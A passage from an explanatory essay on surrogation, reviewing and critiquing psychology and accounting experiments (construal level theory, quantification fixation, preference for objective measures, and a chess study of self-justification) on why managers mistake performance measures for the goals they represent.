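Even if people process measures as concrete things, this may not be why they surrogate. The comparison between measure phrases and strategy phrases shows how participants responded to the wording, and someone who never surrogates might respond the same way. People can find "table" easier than "justice" without mistaking one for the other. A closer test would check whether the people whose brains respond most differently to measures and strategies also surrogate the most. The researchers instead reported an association between surrogation and the amount of brain activity.

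That association has problems beyond the possibility that careful people are both slower and more accurate. Cause and effect could run the other way. A manager who notices that the survey favors one project and the strategy another has to resolve the conflict, which takes time. Noticing the conflict would then cause the long response, and making other managers wait before answering would do little for those who hadn't noticed anything. Brain activity and response time also aren't independent evidence. The fMRI signal tends to build up while a person works on a problem, so people who take longer will often show more activity for that reason alone.

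An experimenter could test whether abstract goals cause surrogation, the mistaking of a measure for what it measures, by randomly assigning managers to read one of two versions of a goal. Some would read that their firm wants to "build lasting customer relationships", and others that it wants "customers who come back every year and ask for staff by name". Both groups would see the same customer survey and the same information about its accuracy. If abstractness causes surrogation, managers who read the concrete version should overweight the survey less.

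### Construal level theory

Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, may explain why strategies seem abstract. Construal level is how abstractly a person represents something. For example, a person can describe locking a door at a low level, by how it is done ("putting a key in the lock"), or at a high level, by why it is done ("securing the house").

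The theory holds that people think more abstractly about things that seem far away. Things can seem far away because they are distant in time or space, involve people unlike oneself, or will probably never happen. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) give the example of a friend's wedding in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. A year ahead, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

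A strategy is distant in most of these ways. It concerns what other people will feel several years from now, if all goes well, whereas this month's survey score is already on the manager's desk. The theory would predict that managers think of the strategy in general terms and of the score in detail. In the theory, construal level is also a frame of mind that can carry over from one task to the next. A manager who has spent the morning on practical details might start the next decision by asking how to raise the score, while one thinking more abstractly might ask why the firm runs a survey at all. If so, anything that makes managers think more abstractly should reduce surrogation.

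The brain-imaging study does not depend on construal level theory. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* cites research on dual coding, context availability and word ratings, but none of the main papers on construal level. The theory is an additional explanation that requires separate evidence.

### A large replication

Hundreds of experiments have tested predictions from construal level theory, and a 2015 review that pooled earlier results found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction. Calderon and colleagues retested this effect with 11,775 participants, recruited by 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. They ran four experiments, one for each kind of distance. Two repeated well-known studies as closely as possible, and the other two adapted the same method because the researchers could not find suitable studies to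 repeat.

Participants read a list of everyday actions and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each, like the two descriptions of locking a door. The score on this test, the Behavior Identification Form, is the number of abstract descriptions a person chooses. The table gives the effect of distance as d, the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. A positive d means distance made people choose abstract descriptions more often, as the theory predicts.

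| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original study (d) | Replication (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing things tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | Moving to a home near their own city or near a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | A person like or unlike themselves doing things | none | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend whose move depended on a job offer with a 95% or 5% chance | none | 0.03 |

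Only distance in time had a detectable effect in the predicted direction, and it was tiny. People who imagined doing things next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, and those who imagined doing them tomorrow chose 9.09. Five of the 19 items showed the predicted effect, and another five showed the opposite.

The results of the social experiment clearly contradicted the theory, but this seems to have been due to a flaw in the test. Many of the abstract descriptions sound more positive than the concrete ones, and participants chose more positive descriptions for people like themselves. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, the effect almost vanished (d = 0.006).

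A flawed method is unlikely to explain these results. Other participants rated the "far" versions as feeling much more distant than the "near" versions, so the instructions did create a sense of distance. The test can also detect abstract thinking. In earlier trials, when researchers directly asked people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms, scores differed by 1.42 standard deviations. The results varied little more among laboratories than they would by chance, so a strong effect in some probably wasn't masked by weak or opposite effects in others.

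The original studies, by contrast, were small, with 32 participants in the one on time and 68 in the one on space. A study would need 4,927 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the new estimate for time. Small studies find such an effect only by luck, and when they do, they exaggerate it. If journals mostly publish the studies that find an effect, a weak effect can look strong for decades.

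The Behavior Identification Form measures only one aspect of abstraction, the difference between how something is done and why. Construal level theory also covers others, such as how broadly people define categories, and a newer version of the form may be more sensitive to distance in time. Distance might therefore still affect abstraction in ways the form doesn't detect. For surrogation, though, the difference between how and why is the relevant one, because the manager's mistake is to focus on how to raise the score and forget why it is used. About 17% of participants also gave a wrong answer when asked what they had imagined, but leaving them out barely changed the estimates.

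### Changing a person's frame of mind

Calderon and colleagues tested whether distance makes people think abstractly, but there might be other ways to get managers to do so. In *Construal level theory and escalation of commitment*, a study of why people continue with failing projects, Benschop, Nuijten and colleagues (2020) tried a common technique on Dutch economics students. One group saw words such as "computer" and wrote down an example of each, such as "laptop". The other group wrote down the category each word belonged to, such as "device", which should make people think more abstractly.

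Naming categories rather than giving examples made little or no difference to how abstractly the students thought. Out of 25 abstract descriptions on the Behavior Identification Form, students who had named categories chose 13.2 on average and those who had given examples chose 12.4, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.326). The exercise also had no detectable effect on whether the 151 students in the analysis decided to go on developing an app that had run into technical trouble. Benschop and colleagues point out that in many earlier experiments with this technique, researchers never checked whether it had changed how people were thinking.

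However, students' own scores on the form did predict their decisions. Those who chose more abstract descriptions were more willing to continue with the failing app, apparently because they gave more weight to how desirable it was and less to how feasible it was. This is only an association, and the students reported those weights after deciding, so they may have been justifying their choice. Still, it fits poorly with the idea that abstract thinking protects people from mistakes. A manager who thinks about a project's purpose may pay less attention to evidence that it isn't working.

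Explaining to workers what their effort leads to might be a more natural way to broaden their view. Shi (2019), in *The Effects of Communication of Causal Linkages and Incentives*, tested this with 120 online workers who played employees making computer chips. In each of three periods, they divided ten points of effort between quantity and quality, and higher quality raised the price of the chips in later periods. Half of the workers received a message from management explaining that better chips would satisfy customers and so raise future prices.

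Shi then measured construal level by asking workers how well various things fitted into categories, such as a purse into clothing or a camel into vehicles. People who think more abstractly should accept more of these doubtful cases. Workers who had received the message gave ratings about 0.6 points higher on a ten-point scale than those who had not. Shi reports this as evidence that the message raised construal level and calls the result "marginally" significant, but its p-value of 0.108 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference, about 0.3 standard deviations, would matter if it were real, but the experiment was too small to tell.

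The message had a much clearer effect on what workers did. Among those who received a fixed amount for each chip, average effort on quality rose from 3.27 points to 4.73, even though only quantity affected their earnings and they gave up pay to do this. Effort on quality also rose, but by less, among workers whose pay depended on the selling price, and the effect across both groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001). This is encouraging for managers who want employees to care about more than the number that determines their pay. But abstract thinking may have played no part in the change, since the message also contained useful information about quality and implied that management cared about it.

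Shi did not measure surrogation. The number of chips was one part of the job, and nobody presented it as a measure of quality or satisfaction, so workers who concentrated on quantity may not have confused it with anything. The message might reduce surrogation by reminding people what a measure is for, but this experiment could not test that.

Another result from the same experiment fits the large replication. Among workers who had not received the message, those whose pay depended on future prices said they thought more about the consequences for later periods, but their construal level was no higher. Shi suggests that having to balance quantity against quality drew their attention to details. Another possible explanation is that thinking about the future doesn't make people think more abstractly.

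Shi's test also shows that construal level theory could predict either less surrogation or more. People in an abstract frame of mind might surrogate less because they keep the purpose in view. But if they accept a purse as clothing, they might also accept a survey score as satisfaction, since a score is a doubtful case of satisfaction in much the same way and people with broad categories might be less inclined to insist on the difference. Without an experiment that measures both effects, there is no good reason to prefer the prediction of less surrogation.

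### How much of the explanation survives

Weak construal effects barely weaken the basic claim that measures are easier to think about than strategies, because a strategy could be hard to picture whether or not distance is the reason. The claim rests on the advantage of concrete words, which psychologists have observed in many kinds of task, and on the brain-imaging study, which suggests that something similar applies to business phrases.

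The results are stronger evidence against the idea that managers surrogate because they think too concretely. There is little reason to expect that asking them to imagine the company in ten years, or to do an exercise about categories, would change how they use a survey. Telling people directly to think about purposes is more promising, since it changed scores on the Behavior Identification Form a lot. But people who have just been told this may choose answers about purposes without thinking that way at work.

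If the cause is that the strategy is hard to picture, making it more concrete would be a better remedy. A manager could discuss particular customers before looking at the scores. This would supply the kind of situation that abstract ideas lack, according to context availability theory. But the concrete description could become another stand-in for the strategy. A manager who thinks of lasting relationships as customers who ask for staff by name may start counting those customers, although some loyal customers never learn anybody's name.

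## Why numbers get more weight than other information

A manager choosing between two projects may have three kinds of evidence about customer satisfaction: a forecast of each project's survey score, notes from customer interviews, and the opinions of a few branch managers. The manager is likely to give the score more weight than the rest, even if it is no more accurate, partly because it is a number.

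Researchers often call numbers "salient", meaning that they stand out. The word covers three separate effects: people find numbers easy to compare, notice them before other information, and regard them as objective. Each effect calls for a different remedy. If a manager gives interview notes little weight because they are hard to compare, putting them on a common scale could help. If the manager overlooks the notes, the firm has to provide a reason to read them. If the manager reads them carefully but dismisses them as opinion, the firm needs to show that the interviews are reliable.

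### Knowing whether a number is good

People give a number little weight when they can't tell whether it is high or low. Hsee (1996) argued in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* that this explains why people's preferences sometimes reverse when they see two options side by side. For example, the number of entries in a dictionary is hard to judge in isolation but easy to judge next to an alternative, so it matters more when people can compare.

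In one of Hsee's experiments, 202 students said how much they would pay for a CD player. One player held 5 discs and had a total harmonic distortion (a measure of sound quality) of 0.003%. The other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. The students all knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Those who saw both players offered more for the 5-disc player, which had better sound, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.06). Those who saw only one player offered more if it was the 20-disc player. Most people have some idea whether 20 discs is a lot, but not whether a distortion of 0.01% is low.

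Hsee gave other students one more fact, that most players on the market had a distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%. These students offered more for the better-sounding player whether they saw one player or both. In a later review, Hsee, Blount, Loewenstein and Max Bazerman concluded that the same hypothesis could explain preference reversals in many studies.

Sound quality and capacity were both numbers in this experiment, so being a number is not enough to make an attribute influential. A manager who sees a satisfaction score of 8.2 for the first time can't tell whether it is good either. But firms usually present a score alongside last year's figure, a target and the scores of other branches, which help the manager judge it, just as the range of distortion on the market helps people judge sound quality. Managers have no such comparisons for "lasting relationships with customers". The hypothesis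 therefore predicts that publishing targets and league tables will make a survey more influential without making it more accurate.

Some of that extra influence is reasonable, because a score is more useful to someone who knows the range. But whatever is easy to judge can also lead people astray. In another study, Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones. Seeing the two sets together reversed the preference. Comparing options side by side can also mislead people, for example by making them care about a difference in sound quality that they would never hear at home. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, asks whether either way of judging is reliable.

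### Quantification fixation

Hsee's hypothesis concerns whether people have enough information to judge an attribute. Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when people have the same information about two attributes but only one is expressed as a number, in *Does counting change what counts?* They ran 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants.

In a typical experiment, Chang and colleagues asked participants to choose between two options, each better on one attribute, and randomly decided which attribute to present as a number. In one experiment, 1,000 online participants chose between a five-star hotel at $400 a night and a three-star hotel at $100. Half saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of star symbols. The other half saw the ratings as 5.0 and 3.0, and the prices as rows of cash symbols. Everyone knew the range of prices and ratings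 on the website, so they could work out what the symbols meant. When the ratings were numbers, 51.6% of participants chose the five-star hotel, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers.

Chang and colleagues call this shift quantification fixation. For one option in each experiment, the table shows how many people chose it when the number described the attribute on which it was better and when the number described the one on which it was worse.

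| Option followed | Participants | Chose it when the number favored it | Chose it when the number favored the rival | Shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better-rated, more expensive hotel | 1,000 | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Intern with the better management grade | 1,000 | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Better-connected, less sustainable conference site | 1,000 | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Employee likelier to advance but also likelier to leave | 1,000 | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
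| Worker with the better score in a math game | 1,000 | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Charity with better finances (in person) | 701 | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| Charity with better finances (national sample) | 602 | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

One possible flaw in the hotel result is that $100 and $400 may look further apart than one cash symbol and four. The later experiments therefore used other formats. Participants choosing an intern saw one grade as a letter and the other as a range such as 93–97%. Those in the conference experiment saw a phrase such as "excellent sustainability score" next to a key in which excellent meant 5 out of 5. The effect was about as large in both experiments, so people weren't just unsure what the words meant.

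In the experiment on promoting an employee, another 1,000 participants saw either numbers for both attributes or words for both. Of those who saw only numbers, 27.9% chose the employee likelier to advance, compared with 32.7% of those who saw only words, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.104). When one attribute was given as a number and the other in words, the figure was 44.2% or 21.8%, depending on which attribute was the number. So numbers distort a choice mainly when people have to weigh them against information in another form, as they usually do in a firm that measures some of its goals and only describes the others.

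### Why people favor the numeric attribute

Chang and colleagues' preferred explanation is "comparison fluency", or how easily people can tell which of two values is better and by how much. Subtracting 3 from 5 takes one step, but someone comparing "moderate" with "excellent" may have to convert both to numbers first.

One experiment tested whether people give numbers less weight when they are harder to use. About 2,000 people chose between two plans for a city park, one with greater benefit to the community and the other more efficient. One of these attributes was scored in numbers and the other was shown in bar graphs. Half of the participants saw the scores as 75/100 and 25/100. The others saw the same quantities written as 51/68 and 23/92, which people in a separate test had rated as much harder to use.

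With the easy numbers, 84.1% chose the more beneficial plan when benefit was given as a number, compared with 75.0% when efficiency was. With the awkward numbers, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%. The effect reversed slightly, with people leaning toward the plan that looked better on the bar graph, although Chang and colleagues describe it as weaker when numbers are hard to compare. This is strong evidence that numbers get more weight because they are easy to compare, since 51/68 is as precise and objective as 75/100, and its oddness should draw at least as much attention. A second experiment with different values again found a weaker effect for awkward numbers (p = 0.025).

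In the national sample of 602 adults, people who said they were more comfortable with numbers were more prone to quantification fixation. The shift grew by about 10 percentage points for each point on a six-point scale of comfort. Their actual skill with numbers, measured by a short test, made no detectable difference. This could be a problem for firms that choose managers partly for being good with figures, since those managers may also be more comfortable with numbers.

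Ease of comparison between options can't fully explain why numbers get more weight, however. In one experiment in the supplementary materials, participants saw only one hotel and decided whether to book it. For the expensive hotel, 72.4% chose to book when its rating was a number, and 40.2% when its price was a number. They may have compared the number with the range they had been given, as Hsee's students could once they knew the market. For the cheap hotel, the format made no clear difference.

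People might also favor a numeric attribute because they take the number as a hint about what matters, as they may have done in Black and colleagues' study. Chang and colleagues tested this by asking 500 people whether cost or travel time mattered more in choosing a restaurant. Among those who expected to see cost in dollars, 72.4% said cost, compared with 76.4% of those who expected to see travel time in minutes instead. If anything, the number made its attribute seem less important. But nobody had set these participants a goal, whereas an employee who receives a monthly score can reasonably infer that management cares about it.

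### Attention and the size of the digits

Experiments on quantification fixation offer little support for another possible explanation, that people look at numbers first or remember them better. Participants who had chosen a hotel later recalled 93.3% of the numeric values correctly and 91.7% of the non-numeric ones, and this small difference did not predict their choices. People still gave numbers more weight when they had to wait ten seconds before choosing. In another of the supplementary experiments, most participants (77.6%) correctly saw that the options differed by the same amount on both attributes, and drawing their attention to this didn't reduce the effect.

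Attention could still matter in more complicated decisions, where nobody can take in everything. In *Performance evaluation criteria and information processing in complex decision making*, He, Kuang and colleagues (2026) argue that what employees pay attention to depends on how their firm evaluates them. Employees who know their boss will judge how they did a task concentrate on the task and whatever stands out in it, while those who have to show how their work serves the company look at a wider range of information.

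The first experiment used the numerosity heuristic, the habit of judging a quantity by its digits while neglecting the unit. A profit of 1,630,000 dollars seems larger than a profit of 1.63 million dollars. This is a clean test because changing the unit doesn't change how much the money is worth.

The participants were 82 students in a part-time accountancy master's program in China who had worked full-time for an average of 1.9 years. Each played a manager at a medical supplies company that was thinking of investing in one of its subsidiaries. They studied two years of the subsidiary's results, estimated its profit for the next year, and recommended how much of $2 million to invest. Half saw the results in dollars and half in millions of dollars.

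They also had to write a justification, and the best 10% would earn a bonus of 100 yuan (about $14). One group justified the process they had used. The other explained why their estimate and recommendation would help the company maximize profit. Everyone had read that this was the company's objective, but only the second group had to address it.

| What participants justified | Unit of the figures | Average profit estimate | Average investment |
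|---|---|---|---|
| Their process | Dollars | $2,173,437 | $1,397,143 |
| Their process | Millions of dollars | $2,021,667 | $1,174,762 |
| Contribution to company goals | Dollars | $2,005,043 | $1,206,100 |
| Contribution to company goals | Millions of dollars | $2,044,125 | $1,278,000 |

Longer numbers raised the average profit estimate by about 8% and the average investment by about 19% among people who justified their process, but the unit made no significant difference among those who wrote about company goals.

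The statistical support for this pattern is weak. He and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. Within the process group, the effect of the unit had a p-value of 0.023 for profit and 0.040 for investment. The claim that the type of justification changes this effect depends on the interaction between justification and unit, which had p-values of 0.032 and 0.050. An ordinary two-tailed test would double all four values, and only the first, at 0.046, would still be below 0.05.

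The tests also adjust for participants' self-reported effort. Without that adjustment, the published averages and standard deviations imply one-tailed p-values for the interaction of about 0.09 for profit and 0.07 for investment. Profit estimates varied far more in the group that saw dollars and justified their process than in any other, so a few very high guesses among its 21 members could account for much of the difference.

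Longer numbers raised profit estimates mainly among the third or so of the sample who reported little effort. This fits Kahneman's view that people correct an easy impression only if they stop to check it.

The written justifications seem to give more direct evidence about attention, though they may reflect the question participants were asked more than what they had noticed. In the 74 completed reports, participants who described their process referred to the subsidiary's past results an average of 7.23 times, compared with 4.33 times for those who wrote about company goals (two-tailed p = 0.004). They made fewer references to the future or to outside conditions, 2.57 compared with 3.82 (two-tailed p = 0.071). Past results made up 72% of the references in the process group and 53% in the other. But someone who has to explain how they reached an estimate will naturally list the figures they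 used, while someone who has to explain how an investment serves the company will talk about its future.

He and colleagues also considered whether writing about company goals made people think more abstractly, as construal level theory might suggest. They gave participants the Behavior Identification Form, scored from 0 to 50. Those who wrote about goals scored higher, averaging 36.10 against 31.38 (p = 0.039). But people who saw dollars also scored higher than those who saw millions (35.76 against 31.61, p = 0.028), which the theory doesn't predict. The scores didn't follow the same pattern as the profit estimates, and adjusting for them left the main results unchanged. So abstract thinking doesn't appear to explain why the goals group was less sensitive to the unit.

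### Fixation on earnings

The second experiment in He and colleagues' article is closer to surrogation because it concerns a measure people use to judge something else. Investors and managers often rely on net income, the profit left after all costs, and pay too little attention to where it came from, a tendency called earnings fixation. For example, a company that sells a building can report the same profit as a company whose business is thriving, but it can't sell the building again next year.

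The 391 participants, who had experience of accounting through work or study, rated how well a subsidiary would perform in the next year on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone saw the same net income. For half, it came almost entirely from the ordinary business. For the others, overheads had risen from 26.6% to 43.6% of gross profit, but a one-off gain from selling assets had offset the effect on net income. As before, participants justified either their process or their contribution to company goals.

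Those who wrote about company goals gave the healthy subsidiary an average of 78.52 and the weaker one 75.45. Those who described their process gave the healthy one 74.28 and the weaker one 76.22. He and colleagues take this as support for their theory, since only the goals group rated the healthy subsidiary higher. But that difference was only about 3 points, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.081, and the one-tailed p-value for the interaction was 0.063.

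The ratings are better evidence that fixation occurs than that it can be cured. People with accounting experience gave nearly the same rating to a growing business and to one whose costs were out of control, whichever justification they had to write. Some of them may have hurried through the online survey, which paid $4, but a manager with many reports to read may not look much more carefully.

He and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred attention from people's judgments and did not measure it. They suggest using eye tracking, which would show whether people who describe their process look less at the line for asset sales, or look at it but fail to use it.

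### The preference for "hard" measures

People can also give a number more weight because of where it came from. Psychologists use the term "lay scientism" for the belief that information from instruments and records is more scientific than human judgment, regardless of how useful each is. In earlier research, people chose between a powerful stereo and one with a richer sound. When power was described as a technical specification and richness as a matter of personal experience, most chose the powerful stereo, even though they said they would enjoy the richer-sounding one more.

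Dai, Kuang and Tang (2016), in *Differential Weighting of Objective Versus Subjective Measures in Performance Evaluation*, tested whether managers judge employees the same way. In their experiment, 71 managers in China played a human resources director and rated the heads of two distribution centers. Some performance measures came from company records, such as the share of warehouse capacity in use. Others were ratings by a vice president, such as how well each head handled emergencies. The two heads differed on four measures, two from company records and two from the vice president. One head beat the targets by an average of 10.3% on the two from records and 4.9% on the two from the vice president. The other head's results were the reverse.

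The participants read that the vice president's ratings had proved about as accurate and reliable as the company's records. They still gave a higher average score to the head who did better on the records, 82.51 out of 100 compared with 80.77 for the other head. The difference of 1.73 points is small but unlikely to be due to chance (one-tailed p = 0.012).

All of these measures were numbers, including the vice president's ratings, which were on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants could compare the ratings as easily as the figures from company records, and a table showed by what percentage each head had beaten every target. Ease of comparison therefore can't explain this result, though it does explain why awkward fractions lose their influence. People seem to favor numbers for both reasons, depending on what other information is available.

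The head who did better on the records might have won because warehouse capacity and equipment maintenance sound more specific than handling emergencies. Dai and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 40 managers in which they changed only the source of the measure. One head was better at innovation and the other at using warehouse space. The better innovator received 1.79 points less than the other head when the innovation score came from the vice president, and 1.90 points more when it came from project records. The difference between the two conditions was in the predicted direction but only marginally significant (one-tailed p = 0.066).

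A separate group of 34 managers, who didn't know how the company would obtain each measure, rated all five as about equally important. Another 40 managers thought judgment was the right way to assess how people handle emergencies and develop staff. This makes it less likely that participants objected to subjective ratings as such.

The participants may still have acted reasonably. Managers know that bosses have favorites, and one sentence in the instructions may not have persuaded them that this vice president was an exception. If they believed that the ratings contained more error than the records, they were right, by the statistical benchmark, to give the ratings less weight. Dai and colleagues did not test whether participants believed the instructions. The evidence that people prefer records because they seem more scientific is also weak. Participants who gave more weight to the records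 were somewhat more likely to call their own ratings scientific and objective, but people may say this to defend a choice they have already made.

### Overweighting a number without mistaking it for the goal

None of these studies shows that people believe the number is the thing they care about. In most of the choices Chang and colleagues used, the two attributes were separate goals. For example, a traveler wants both a low price and a good hotel, and one who gives too much weight to the price hasn't confused it with quality.

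The size of the effect also suggests that people did not simply replace the whole question with "Which option has the better number?" If they had, they would always have chosen that option, and switching which attribute was given as a number would have shifted choices by 100 percentage points. The actual shifts were between 9 and 30 points for numbers that were easy to compare. For many people the format made no difference, and others may have been close to indifferent between the options before the format changed their choice.

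Even so, favoring numbers can produce the same choices as surrogation. In the earlier choice between projects A and B, suppose the independent evidence for B consists of interview notes, and the manager gives them only 80% of the weight they deserve. The manager then expects a gain of 4.8 from B instead of 6. Because the expected gain from A is 5, the manager chooses A despite understanding the survey perfectly. Chang and colleagues raise this possibility when they ask whether people overweight numbers or neglect everything else. Explaining the survey's flaws wouldn't correct this manager's mistake, which was giving the interview notes too little weight.

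One of their experiments does involve measures that stand for something else. Participants hired another online worker and earned 5 cents for each trivia question the worker answered correctly. They saw each candidate's scores in a math game and a game about judging angles, one as a number and the other as a bar. The math score was the better guide to trivia performance, but participants who saw the angles score as a number were less likely to choose the candidate with the higher math score, and they earned about 6% less. They seem to have put too much weight on a measure, since they were paid for the construct itself, trivia performance, and probably didn't grow attached to high scores during a three-minute survey. This isn't full surrogation, though, because they had no reason to think that judging angles was the same as knowing trivia.

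The study of net income leaves more room for real confusion. Someone who thinks that profit is the health of a business would give both subsidiaries the same rating, but so would someone who missed the asset sale or didn't realize it was a one-off. He and colleagues could have told these people apart by asking, after the ratings, what the subsidiary's profit would have been without the sale. Anyone who answered correctly but still saw no difference between the two businesses would be much more likely to be showing surrogation.

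## Self-justification, or beliefs that follow behavior

With attribute substitution, concreteness and the pull of numbers, the misjudgment comes before the behavior, as when a manager trusts a survey too much and so picks the wrong project. Self-justification reverses this order. When a firm begins to pay or judge people by a measure, they change how they work to score well, knowing that this does little for the construct. They later come to believe that the measure is accurate, because that belief makes their behavior look sensible.

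The help-desk technician who closes easy tickets for a bonus is gaming the measure at first. After months of leaving people with serious problems in the queue, the technician may start surrogating, coming to believe that a high ticket count really is good service.

The belief may not have to change much. Suppose a manager in the earlier choice between projects A and B knows that B is better but picks A for the bonus. To see A as the better project, the manager only has to raise the survey's weight from 0.5 to slightly above 0.6. If the firm then withdraws the bonus, this manager will keep choosing A.

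### Cognitive dissonance

The theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger proposed in 1957, may explain why people change their beliefs to fit their behavior. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their thoughts conflict with each other or with something they have done. Festinger argued that people try to get rid of this discomfort. They can't undo what they have done, so they often change what they think about it.

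In an early experiment, Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a dull task had been interesting. Students who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did. According to the theory, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but students who had lied for $1 needed another reason and found one by deciding that the task hadn't been so dull.

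The accounting researcher Robert Bloomfield linked cognitive dissonance to surrogation in *Rethinking Managerial Reporting* (2015). If the link is right, the technician's discomfort comes from knowing that hard tickets matter and leaving them in the queue anyway. Believing in the ticket count removes the conflict. But the technician could also remove it by going back to the hard tickets, blaming the boss, or deciding that a slow help desk does little harm. Dissonance theory doesn't specify in advance which of these a person will choose, so it explains surrogation more easily than it predicts it.

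Dissonance theory predicts that, among people who have distorted their work to the same degree, those who did it for a small bonus will end up with more faith in the measure. A large bonus is a good excuse for chasing a measure, just as $20 was a good excuse for lying. But larger bonuses also lead more people to distort their work, so their overall effect on surrogation could go either way. Choi and colleagues' finding that pay increases surrogation is compatible with dissonance, but it doesn't test this prediction.

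### The chess experiment

The main evidence for self-justification comes from *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting* (2019), in which Bentley asked experienced chess players to bet on unfinished games. Chess suits the study because it has both a crude measure of who is winning and a much better one. The crude measure is the material count, which adds up the pieces each side has left and ignores where they stand. The better one is the engine score, a computer's evaluation of the whole position, including the pieces, which side controls the board, and how well each side can defend itself.

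Some players acted as employees and others as bosses. In each of three phases, the employees studied ten chessboards and the material count for each. They bet on whether white or black would win, and wrote a few sentences explaining each bet. In the first phase they bet for themselves. In the second they bet on behalf of a boss, who judged four employees at a time and divided a bonus among them. In the third they bet for themselves again.

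The boss saw the bets and the material counts, but not the boards, the engine scores or the results of the games. An employee who bet heavily on a side with a strong attack but no extra pieces would therefore look reckless. Betting on extra pieces was safer, because the boss could see the reason for it.

Bentley let the boss read the employees' explanations in half of the experiment's conditions. Employees in those conditions could defend a bet that the material count didn't support, though the boss couldn't check what they wrote.

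To detect bias toward the material count, Bentley compared bets on games in which one side's advantage came almost entirely from its pieces with bets on games in which it came almost entirely from their positions. Strategic Finance, in an article that Bentley co-wrote, gives this pair:

| Source of the advantage | Engine score | Material count |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pieces | 4.34 | 4 |
| Better position | 4.36 | 0 |

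The leading side is about equally far ahead in both games, so experienced players should bet about the same on each. Bias is the difference between the two kinds of bet:

bias = average bet on games with a material advantage − average bet on games with a positional advantage

Someone who bets boldly on everything has no bias by this formula, because the boldness cancels out. Some bias could be reasonable, since human players may find it easier to win with an extra rook than with a better position. The important comparison is therefore between each player's bias in the first phase and in the later phases. Operational distortion is the increase from the first phase to the second, and surrogation is the part of that increase that remains in the third.

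Here is how the calculation works for one imaginary player:

| Phase | Average bet, material advantage | Average bet, positional advantage | Bias | Increase since first phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boss | 70 | 60 | 10 | |
| With the boss | 80 | 45 | 35 | 25 (distortion) |
| After the boss | 75 | 55 | 20 | 10 (surrogation) |

When the boss could not read the explanations, employees' bias rose in the second phase and stayed above its original level in the third. When the boss could read them, employees kept betting much as they had before and showed no sign of surrogation afterward. Once they were betting for themselves again, they were also more likely to write about aspects of the games that the material count leaves out.

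Two further results bear on why this happened. The first is that distortion partly explained surrogation. Statisticians call this mediation, and it works by splitting an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate step and a part that does not:

total effect = (effect of evaluation on distortion × effect of distortion on surrogation) + direct effect

For example, suppose that evaluation raises distortion by 25 points and that each point of distortion adds 0.3 points of surrogation. Distortion then accounts for 7.5 points of surrogation. If evaluation raises surrogation by 10 points in total, the other 2.5 must come about in some other way. Bentley's result is consistent with self-justification, which requires people to change their behavior before their beliefs.

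Second, the effect was larger among people with a strong preference for consistency, a trait that psychologists measure with a questionnaire. These people should find it especially unpleasant to believe one thing and do another, so they should have the most to gain from changing their beliefs.

### Belief, habit or attention

Bentley interprets the bias that remained in the third phase as a sign that players had come to believe the material count was more accurate than it is. Ordinary gaming is an unlikely explanation, because players were betting for themselves again and had nothing to gain by impressing a boss. Tiredness, practice or seeing the material count alone can't explain the difference between the groups, since both went through the same phases and saw the same information.

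Habit is harder to rule out. Players who had spent ten games betting on extra pieces might have kept doing so without thinking. Ten games is little time to form a habit, especially for people who had been playing chess for years, but the third phase was short too.

A more serious possibility is that the players' attention changed rather than their beliefs. A player who needs to impress a boss with the material count has less reason to study the position, and may still be looking mainly at the pieces a few minutes later. This would fit what players wrote in the third phase, when those whose explanations had reached the boss wrote more about other aspects of the games, perhaps because they had never stopped looking at them. But players who had come to believe in the material count would also write less about anything else, so we can't tell the two possibilities apart from what players wrote.

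Attention also seems more plausible than a general change of belief. Experienced players have won and lost many games in which the material count was misleading, and ten bets probably didn't outweigh them all. The players may instead have formed a narrower belief, such as that the count was a good guide to the games in the experiment.

The mediation result does little to separate self-justification from habit or attention, which also predict that the players who distorted their bets most would show the most bias later. Bentley could randomly assign who got to explain their bets to a boss, but not how much each player would respond. More suggestible players may have moved further toward the material count in both phases, without the first change causing the second.

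The result about consistency is better evidence for dissonance, since there is no obvious reason why people who like consistency would be more prone to lapses of attention. However, such people may also like to behave the same way from one day to the next, in which case they might have kept betting on extra pieces to match their earlier bets, whatever they believed about the material count.

Asking players at the end to estimate how often the side with more pieces goes on to win would have measured their belief directly. An experimenter could also ask half of them to describe the position before betting. If the bias comes from inattention to the position, this should remove it almost at once, whereas players who had come to trust the material count would still give the position too little weight after studying it.

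### A large replication fails

The chess experiment doesn't establish whether dissonance was the cause, so the explanation depends heavily on the strength of other evidence for dissonance. Much of that evidence comes from a method called induced compliance, in which researchers get people to argue for something they oppose and then check whether their attitudes have changed. Typically, the researchers tell some participants that they are free to refuse and just instruct the others to begin. People who feel free to refuse can't blame the experimenter for what they write, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitudes more.

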